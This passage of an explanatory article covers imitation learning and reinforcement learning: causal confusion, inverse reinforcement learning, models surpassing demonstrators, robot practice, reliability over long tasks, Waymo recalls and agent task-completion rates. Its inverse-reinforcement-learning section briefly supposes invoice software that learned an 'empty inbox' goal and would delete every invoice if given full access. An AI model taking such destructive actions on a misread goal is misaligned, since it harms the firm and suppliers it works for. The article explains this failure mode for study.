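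π(a | o) = Σ_z P(z | o) π*(a | o, z)

Here that means approving with a probability of 0.7. More footage makes this number more precise but doesn't bring the policy closer to the rule. The estimate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 recorded invoices, and by about half a point with 10,000. A clerk who approved 70% of these invoices at random would leave recordings with the same statistics, and so would one who asked a manager who says yes seven times in ten, so no amount of this data can show which rule the clerk followed.

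The table shows what happens when software takes over, first in a normal month and then in a month when a haulier has broken down and only 20% of the goods have arrived. One version of the software approves 70% of these invoices at random, and the other always takes the more common action.

| Who decides | Month | Correct decisions | Paid, but goods not there | Held, but goods there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
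| Clerk | Either | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy, 70% at random | Normal | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Policy, always approves | Normal | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Policy, 70% at random | Haulier broken down | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Policy, always approves | Haulier broken down | 20% | 80% | 0% |

In the second month, the clerk would automatically approve fewer invoices, but neither policy changes, because nothing on the screen has.

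The footage may contain hints of the call, such as four minutes without any typing. The pause shows that the clerk was doing something else, but it doesn't show what the warehouse said. A policy with a memory might learn to wait four minutes before approving, which would be another case of causal confusion. If the clerk types "received" into a notes field after approving, an inverse dynamics model can use the note to label the click, but the policy has to decide before the note exists.

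The remedy is to add the missing information to the input, by recording the call or connecting the software to the warehouse's delivery records. The developer first has to notice that something is missing. One warning sign is that a person keeps making different decisions on screens that look alike. The software could pass such invoices to the clerk until someone finds out why the decisions differ.

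### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover what the demonstrator wanted, instead of copying what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a score and searches for behaviour that earns it, while the inverse version starts from behaviour and searches for a score that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. They look for a reward R under which the demonstrator's policy π* does at least as well as every other policy π:

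E_π*[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≥ E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here s is the situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A robot can pursue the same goal as a person even when its body cannot copy the person's movements. If the inferred goal is to put a plate on the shelf without breaking it, the robot could practise until it found a grip that suited its two fingers. It would need somewhere safe to practise, because it would start out knowing the goal but not how to move to achieve it.

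Many rewards satisfy the condition. A reward of zero for everything does, because every policy then scores the same. Doubling all the rewards in a solution gives another solution. So does choosing any number Φ(s) for each situation s and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a long run of work, these additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting situation and not on the policy. For example, the clerk might get a bonus for opening an invoice and lose it on closing it. Doubling and cancelling bonuses are harmless because they leave the best behaviour unchanged. Algorithms can exclude the zero reward by requiring the demonstrator's policy to beat the alternatives by some margin.

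A bigger problem is that two goals can agree on everything in the recordings but differ elsewhere. The clerk might be filing invoices to pay suppliers what they are owed, or to have an empty inbox by Friday. Deleting the invoices would empty the inbox faster, so if the clerk could have deleted them and didn't, the algorithm can rule out the inbox goal. This works only if the developer knows which options the clerk had, because the footage doesn't show the ones the clerk rejected. If the clerk's account had no delete button, both goals fit every recording, and software trained on the inbox goal would delete all the invoices if given full access.

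People also make mistakes, so many versions of the method assume only that better actions are more likely:

P(a | o) ∝ exp(β R(o, a))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions, this has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. Applied to the invoices without a delivery note, it gives

β [R(approve) − R(hold)] = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

This describes a clerk who mildly prefers approving and is often careless or indifferent, but the real clerk cares a great deal about which invoices to approve and got every one right. Even without a hidden phone call, the recordings would determine only the product of β and the gap in reward, so a careful person with a weak preference would look the same as a careless one with a strong preference.

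Watching the clerk in a new situation can narrow down the possible goals much faster than recording more ordinary days. For example, watching the clerk for a week with a working delete button would distinguish the inbox goal from the supplier goal. A developer could also ask the clerk, who would probably mention the phone calls too.

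## Whether an imitator can surpass its teachers

Software that copies a clerk's filing seems unable to become better at it than the clerk. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, write that a policy trained by imitation can at best match the performance in its demonstrations. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot models, gives this limit as a reason to add reinforcement learning. In distillation, the limit is the ability of the stronger model that provides the demonstrations.

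A policy that reproduces its demonstrators exactly, mistakes included, cannot surpass them. A policy can do better by leaving out the mistakes or by combining what different people do well.

### Why exact copying has a ceiling

Suppose k people supply the demonstrations. A perfectly trained clone gives each action the average of the probabilities with which those people would choose it:

π(a | o) = (1/k) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | o)

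If the clone then picks actions at random with these probabilities, its average score R is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best person's:

R(π) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(πᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(πᵢ)

A clone trained on three clerks who file 95%, 90% and 70% of invoices correctly would file 85% correctly, the average of their rates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove this in *Transcendence* (2024), assuming that each person is equally likely to have handled any given case. Offices often don't assign work that way. If the clerk who understands customs paperwork handles all the customs invoices, the recordings are better than any one clerk's work would have been, and an exact copy may also be better.

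### Leaving out the mistakes

Suppose many people face the same chess position, and 40% choose the best move while the other 60% split evenly among six different errors. A clone that picks moves with these probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time, but a clone that always picks the most common move finds it every time. If the other 60% all make the same error, the second clone makes that error every time.

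Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature, τ. In the usual formula, the policy picks action a with probability

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

where p(a) is the probability it learned. At τ = 1 it copies the recorded proportions, and as τ approaches 0 it always takes the likeliest action. The table shows how often the policy finds the best move.

| Temperature | Six different errors, 10% each | One shared error, 60% |
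|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature therefore acts as a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled this way can surpass a single demonstrator if that person's mistakes are random. Someone who plays the best of 30 moves 70% of the time and otherwise picks a move at random will choose the best move 71% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, so the most common choice is always correct.

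In practice, people often make the same mistakes. If most of the clerks believe the invoice date decides the folder, but the firm's rule is to use the payment date, a majority vote will use the wrong date for every invoice.

### A chess model stronger than the players it copied

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 50 million weights to continue written records of chess games from the website Lichess. They gave the models no board, no rules and no labels for good moves. Each model learned only from games by players rated below a certain limit. It then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

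At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95% of the points against one rated 1000, and 76% against one rated 1300. The models surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 2.15 percentage points on average and by over 5 points in some positions. The model played Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. It was still a weak player, but it blundered less in decisive positions.

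The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less scattered mistakes among its demonstrators. In common positions, these players chose from a narrower range of moves than those in the lower-rated datasets. Random errors may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not fully account for the gap between 1500 and 2000. However, all three models ended up with similar ratings, so a small model that is not given the board position may also be unable to exceed about 1500, whatever its training data.

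The researchers caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. Sampling at a low temperature cancels errors in the demonstrations themselves, whereas the ensembles that Lazzati and colleagues used with robots cancelled errors that the networks made in copying.

### Combining skills from different people

A policy can also surpass its teachers when they are good at different things. Suppose three clerks each understand one type of invoice perfectly and guess among ten folders for the other two types. The three types are equally common, so each clerk files 40% of invoices correctly, which is the third they understand plus a tenth of the rest.

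For any given invoice, one clerk knows the right folder and the other two guess. On average, the right folder gets (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%, of the clerks' choices, and each wrong folder gets under 7%. A clone that always picks the most common choice files every invoice correctly, although no clerk files more than 40% of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

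This also depends on what people do when they don't know the answer. If the two clerks who don't understand customs invoices both put them in "Miscellaneous", they outvote the expert two to one. A developer who knows which clerk is the expert can avoid this by labelling the recordings, as Physical Intelligence did when it marked the quality of the demonstrations for π0.7.

A policy can also combine different operators' skills in sequence. If one operator is best at flattening a shirt and another at folding it, a policy that copies the first operator's flattening and the second's folding could do the whole job better than either. But it has to move smoothly from flattening to folding, and the second operator may never have demonstrated folding a shirt that the first had flattened.

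### What no recorded person can do

Majority voting and combining skills both select from actions people took in the recordings. If nobody in the recordings plays the best move, the policy gives it a probability near zero, and a lower temperature reduces that probability further.

Some skills have no human demonstrator. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, points out that nobody can show another person how to twitch their muscles. A teacher can say "Paris", but the pupil has to discover which movements of their own mouth produce the word. Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's movements exactly, he would make a different sound because their bodies differ.

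When people demonstrate a task by operating a robot through remote controls, the recordings show what they can do with those controls, which may be much slower and clumsier than what the robot's motors allow. More recordings by the same operators would not show how fast the robot could fold a shirt.

### From human games to self-play

Reinforcement learning can make a rare action common if the action scores well. Suppose a policy plays an excellent move once in a thousand games. A majority vote among the original players would have eliminated the move, but if each round of training doubles the odds of playing it, the policy plays it about half the time after ten rounds.

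Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned the board game Go from records of human games, then improved by playing against itself and found moves that people had not seen before (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*). In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It started with random moves and the rules of Go, improved through self-play, and beat the version that had defeated Lee.

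Imitation had therefore been useful for AlphaGo but not necessary. But Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. A computer can play huge numbers of games without wearing anything out, and the rules determine exactly what each move does. Even two players who move at random eventually finish a game, and one of them wins, so a program has results to learn from right from the start.

A robot that moves at random almost never folds a towel. Suppose a fold takes 20 correct choices in a row, each from ten options. Random choices succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. A cloned policy that gets each choice right 80% of the time succeeds in 1.2% of attempts, or about once in 87. That rate is low, but it gives reinforcement learning enough successes to learn from. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft player needed its video pretraining for the same reason.

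### A robot that practises

Physical Intelligence used this order of training for π\*0.6, a predecessor of π0.7. Its method combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts:

1. The developers pretrain the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
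4. The developers train the policy again on everything collected for the task so far, starting from the pretrained version, and return to step 3 if they want further improvement.

The difficulty in step 4 is deciding which actions helped. An attempt to make coffee contains thousands of actions, and the mark at the end gives only one result. Amin and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a value function, to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete. In training, failed attempts count as if they had a very large number of steps left. If n(o) is the prediction for observation o, the advantage of the actions taken over the next N steps is

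A = n(oₜ) − N − n(oₜ₊ₙ)

where the last observation comes N steps after the first. Suppose the network predicts 600 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +50. If the robot had dropped the cup and the prediction had risen to 620, the advantage would be −70.

The computer compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. As with the quality labels in π0.7, the policy learns from all the actions, good and bad, and the developers ask for positive ones when they use it. They label all human corrections positive because they assume that an expert's corrections are good.

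The robot can surpass its demonstrations this way because its own attempts vary. If it happens to grip a sleeve in a way that saves two seconds, that grip gets a positive label and becomes more common in the next round. Further variations then start from the better grip.

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. For example, a robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 60% of them has a throughput of 12. If it speeds up to 30 attempts an hour and succeeds in 80%, its throughput doubles to 24. The table shows the gains they report over a version with the same pretraining and demonstrations that had not learned from the robot's own attempts.

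| Task | Robot's attempts | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300, no corrections | Up by about 50% |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 960, of which 360 had corrections | About doubled |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | With and without corrections | More than doubled |
| Double espresso | With and without corrections | More than doubled |

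Failures on the varied laundry and espresso tasks also fell by about half. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Throughput on the boxes, however, fell after the first round before rising in the second.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

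The corrections could not have done all of this. Amin and colleagues explain that taking over a moving robot is disruptive, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little to improve qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find by itself. The expert has a larger role in DAgger's theory, in which the policy has to match the expert's answers.

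These results show that practice improves a policy beyond what it learned from demonstrations. They don't show that π\*0.6 surpassed its human teachers, because it was compared with earlier versions of the policy, not with the operators. The robot still needed people to judge its attempts, intervene and reset the scene. It explored only through random variation in its actions and through human corrections, which can refine a fold but are unlikely to lead to a completely different one.

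### How much of the learning should come from experience

Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, think practice should play a much larger part. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, his investors Huang and Lin describe its plan as "No pre-training. No imitation."

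Sutton argues that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he accepts that language models produce new things but says that ordinary ones cannot evaluate them, so they lose good new ideas as easily as bad ones. He exempts systems that add some form of evaluation from this criticism, and he counts AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code as capable of real discovery. He also says that imitation can be valuable without surpassing anyone, since a copy may be faster, cheaper or easier to duplicate than the original.

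He also complains that today's language models stop learning once people start using them. In the Sequoia interview, he argues that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so an agent will always meet things its training left out and has to keep learning. Javed doubts that artificial training data can solve this, because human experts still have to decide which data is worth generating. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

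Sutton still accepts some knowledge learned from people. "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge," he says in the interview, and Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they like if the system keeps learning afterwards. Their position is milder than the plan Huang and Lin describe for Silver's company.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, thinks imitation is a necessary stage on the way to systems that learn from experience. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he compares pretrained language models to fossil fuels, which were also a necessary step, and argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other.

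The mathematics supports him on this last point. The basic loss for reinforcement learning is the behaviour-cloning loss with each action weighted by its advantage A, so the two losses are the same when A is 1 for every demonstrated action. This overlap is explicit in step 2 of π\*0.6, where the developers label every demonstrated action positive. The methods differ in who produces the actions and what decides whether they were good. That difference is also Sutton's point, since only the policy's own attempts can contain something that no demonstrator did.

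Alfred Lin, one of the Sequoia interviewers, argues that people's brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, but children at school can absorb what others learned over that time far faster than they could learn it from experience. Sutton agrees that learning from others is extremely important, but says that school accounts for only a tiny fraction of what people learn and that squirrels manage without it. Javed thinks agents should learn about human culture as part of their experience.

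Much of the disagreement depends on how easily a system can get results it can learn from before it has learned anything. AlphaGo Zero could do so because every game of Go has a winner, but the Minecraft player could not, nor could the language models that Chu and colleagues tried to train by reinforcement learning alone. For towels and invoices, starting with demonstrations seems sensible today. It may not always be necessary, since a robot with an accurate enough simulator might be able to practise as easily as a Go program.

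### A proof that nobody could demonstrate

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording.

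The problem concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In an ordinary finite-dimensional space with complex numbers, every such rule T has at least one line through the origin that it maps into itself. The line is an invariant subspace, a smaller space M inside the larger one with

T(M) ⊆ M

Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. They asked whether every bounded operator, which stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that some do not by constructing one.

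There was no solution to copy, and copying the conclusions of experts who had attempted the problem would have given the wrong answer. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew it after a gap was found. In 2023, Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper that also argued the answer was yes.

Claude still drew on earlier work. On 5 November it had read OpenAI's construction for an easier problem, in which the operator only has to avoid subspaces that are also invariant under every operator that commutes with it. That construction kept the operator's blocks separate, whereas Claude linked copies of the same block through small perturbations. The proof builds the operator as a limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then shows that assuming it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

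The other ingredient was a reliable way to check the result. Anthropic published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted it in an independent rerun. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem, which proof checkers cannot verify.

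The proof can support both sides of the debate. Claude learned mathematics from what people had written, as Patel's argument would suggest, and it built on a recent paper. But it went beyond those sources, in a field where a system can test its ideas, as Sutton's account of discovery requires. The proof's history does not show how much came from pretraining, from reinforcement learning or from the search for this particular answer.

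Sutton gives a reason why mathematics is an easier case than most. In mathematics, as in Go, people already know exactly what each move does, so a system can plan ahead without first learning how its world works. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who goes further and objects that progress in areas with automatic evaluation does not carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments.

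π\*0.6 shows that practice can work in the physical world too, but at a higher price for each attempt. A failed proof costs some computing time, while a failed fold needs a robot, a person to judge it and someone to lay the shirt out again. Invoice software that practised on live accounts would make real payments, and nobody might discover which ones were wrong until the audit.

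## From a copied task to an automated job

A robot that folds nine in ten shirts correctly still needs someone to find and refold the tenth. If that person has to stand beside the robot all day, the laundry still has to pay a worker after buying the robot.

### Getting fifty steps right

Suppose that closing a client's monthly accounts takes 50 steps, all of which have to be right. If software gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake in one step makes other mistakes neither more nor less likely, it completes the whole job with probability

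P = p⁵⁰

At 99% accuracy per step, the software would complete 61% of the jobs and spoil about two sets of accounts in five. At 99.9%, it would complete 95%. To complete 99% of the jobs, it could make only one mistake in about 5,000 steps.

Software can also catch its own mistakes. If it repairs a share r of them before they do any harm, the formula becomes

P = [1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)]⁵⁰

| Success per step | No recovery | Recovers from half | Recovers from 90% |
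|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 78% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten is worth as much as making a tenth as many.

### Failures with a shared cause

Real mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose the software can't handle a currency that 1% of the clients trade in, and it gets all 50 steps wrong for them and every step right for everyone else. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of the jobs instead of the 61% expected if mistakes were independent. If no job ever contained more than one mistake, it would complete only 50%. A 99% success rate per step can therefore mean that anywhere from 50% to 99% of jobs are completed, so a buyer needs results for whole jobs.

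Testing each step separately can also overstate how well a robot will do the whole job. A robot that starts every test with a flat shirt may do worse with the slightly crooked one left by its previous step, because errors within a task tend to grow.

Copies of the same policy also share its weaknesses, so they are likely to fail on the same invoice, whereas human clerks make different mistakes on different days. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). A support team big enough for an average day would be too small when many copies need help at once.

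### Events too rare to record

Consider something that happens once in 10,000 attempts, such as an invoice meant for another company with the same name. The chance that n demonstrations include at least one example is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

On average, the first example appears after 10,000 demonstrations, but there is a 37% chance that the first 10,000 contain none. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of seeing one needs about 30,000. The 1,600 demonstrations in Lin and colleagues' recipe for robots would have a 15% chance of including one, and the clerk's twenty invoices would have a 0.2% chance. A single example may not be enough to learn from, and collecting 50 would take about half a million demonstrations.

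A firm could ignore one such event, but there are usually many kinds. If 200 different events each happen once in 10,000 attempts, about 2% of attempts involve at least one of them. After 10,000 demonstrations, about 74 of the 200 would still be missing from the recordings, and after 30,000, about 10 would. Staging rare events is much quicker than waiting for them, but developers can only stage the ones they think of.

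### From ALVINN to driverless taxis

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem early, because most driving is uneventful. Lu, Fu and colleagues (*Imitation Is Not Enough*, 2022) studied it at Waymo using over 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if an existing planning program drove them in simulation. They then used difficult segments as a stand-in for rare ones.

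They compared four ways of training a policy. The first was behaviour cloning. The second also imitated people, but practised in a simulator so that the policy encountered the results of its own actions. The third used only reinforcement learning, with a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The fourth combined this penalty with behaviour cloning by maximising

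E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(oₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E₍ₒ,ₐ₎∼D [ log π_w(a | o) ]

where R is the reward, γ gives later rewards less weight, D is the set of recordings and λ sets the strength of imitation. In ordinary traffic both terms guide the policy. In situations with few recordings, the reward does most of the work.

The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road in simulation, after training on the hardest 10% of segments.

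| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all segments it failed slightly more often, and it covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving timidly. The simulation was also crude, since the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In 15 of the 40 combined-method failures the researchers examined, the policy's car departed from the recording and another car then ran into it.

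Concentrating training on difficult cases helped only up to a point. Behaviour cloning failed on 7.7% of the hardest segments when trained on only the hardest 1%, probably because that provided too few demonstrations.

Waymo has since moved further from copying people. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves than people drove to train them. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a separate model, the critic, used to detect poor driving in recordings of real trips. Waymo then creates better alternatives to what the car did and trains on those. On the road, separate software checks each path the driving model generates.

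Waymo simulates events that its cars have never encountered. Its simulator (Waymo, 2026) is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. The simulator can produce camera images and laser-scanner readings of a tornado, an elephant in the road, or a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

That was in February. On 20 April an empty Waymo taxi approached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, slowed down, and drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waymo had counted nearly 200 million driverless miles by February. The software had recognised the hazard, so the weakness was in its response. Simulating floods had evidently not been enough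 to prevent this, though Waymo has not said whether it had trained the cars on that kind of road.

Waymo first responded by restricting where and when the cars drove in bad weather. It paused the service when heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November. One car had broken down and another was blocking a flooded junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

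Waymo issued two more recalls later that month because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California had already barred the cars from its freeways.

Fixing a known case can also be hard. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A year later, regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026). More driving and more public attention could explain some of those reports.

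Despite these failures, Waymo provides over half a million driverless trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), and reports over 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have. It achieved this partly by limiting its cars to certain cities, roads and weather. A firm can limit invoice software in the same way, by giving it only invoices from familiar suppliers and leaving the rest to the clerk.

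### Simple tasks at 99%

A robot at a packing table has an easier job, because its owner controls what reaches the table. In April 2026, Generalist AI presented GEN-1, which succeeded 99% of the time on average after about an hour of robot data per task. Its predecessor averaged 64%, and the same kind of model without pretraining averaged 19%. These averages match the results for the three tasks with published comparisons: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. (GEN-1.5 later learned short tasks from five minutes of data, but reached only 83%.)

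Generalist AI also showed long runs without human help. If a system completes n independent attempts without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Task | Attempts in a row without help | Failure rate that the run would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | Above 3.5% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 | Above 3% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | Above 1.5% |
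| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | Over 200 | Above 1.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | Above 0.17% |

The robot also sorted car parts into kits for more than an hour. The run with blocks is the most impressive, since a robot with a 99% success rate would have almost no chance of completing 1,800 attempts without a failure. The limits in the table assume that these were ordinary runs, and the true failure rates could be higher if the company picked the best of several. None of the runs is long enough to test how the robot handles an event that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

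GEN-1 is reliable partly because it can recover when something goes wrong. When someone knocked a washer in its gripper out of place, the robot could put it down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to adjust its grip, or use the other hand. Generalist AI says that GEN-1 did not reach 99% reliability on every task the company tried, and that some work requires more than 99%.

Whether a 99% success rate is enough depends on the speed of the work and the consequences of a failure. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds. If it did nothing else, it would fold nearly 300 an hour and fail about three times. A person who needed two minutes to deal with each failure would spend about six minutes an hour on each robot, and so could look after several, though fewer than ten because failures sometimes coincide. If the work consists of five such tasks in a row, the success rate falls to 95%, and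 the same person can look after fewer robots.

### A fine-tuning service and its customers

Until recently, a company needed specialists and computers to fine-tune a robot model for its own task. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began testing a service that handles the fine-tuning. Customers upload recordings, start the process on Physical Intelligence's computers, and connect their robot to the finished model over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same cycle for all customers: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next.

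Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, spent four days on this cycle. Its robot can now smooth the rough edges of spacers used to build more robots of the same kind. In Utah, a wheel loader with nobody in the cab scoops up material and tips it into a truck. The announcement shows videos of these applications but gives no success rates for them.

Two earlier partners did provide numbers, which Physical Intelligence (2026) published in February. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine put their autonomy at 92%, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time, so people would control its robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour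 day. If Ultra measures it the same way, people would control its robot for about 17 minutes.

A success rate doesn't measure how autonomous a robot is, because people correct the robot's work before customers receive it. Both companies employ staff who take over remotely when a robot gets stuck, and Ultra also uses these interventions as training data for its next model. When one remote worker covers several robots, this can save a lot of labour even if no robot is reliable enough to work alone.

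Some of the progress came from pretraining rather than brief fine-tuning. When Physical Intelligence also added Weave's recordings to the pretraining data, missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. A new customer who only fine-tunes a finished model may not get the same benefit.

The service also leaves much of the work to the customer. 中村 (2026) points out in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that someone still has to connect and adjust the robot, test it on site and deal with failures. The internet connection is another weak point. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* warns that even a half-second delay could cause a serious accident, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some early users had network problems.

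### Research tasks and the researcher's job

OpenAI has unusually detailed figures on how often AI agents complete real office work, in this case its own research. The agents are general-purpose models and not clones of particular researchers, but the company faces the same question about what is left for people to do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work:

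| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that some of the increase since March may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

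If each hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would lower its success rate from 46% to 21%. The longer tasks actually succeeded 35% of the time. The gap may arise because agents recover from many of their mistakes, or because they fail mainly on certain kinds of task, regardless of length. Researchers may also choose more carefully which long tasks to hand over.

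An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person has to redo every failed attempt from scratch, delegating takes c + (1 − p)t hours on average, which is less than t only when

c < pt

At a success rate of 25%, automation saves time only if checking takes less than a quarter as long as doing the work. At 79%, checking can take just over three quarters as long. This optimistically assumes that the check finds every mistake. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can need a lot of correction.

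Agents can handle only much shorter tasks if people need to rely on the results without checking them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Benchmarks suggest that agents can handle tasks of many hours, but benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear answers. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks at work depend on one another and on other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

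A job is also a collection of tasks, and automating some of them makes the others more important. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

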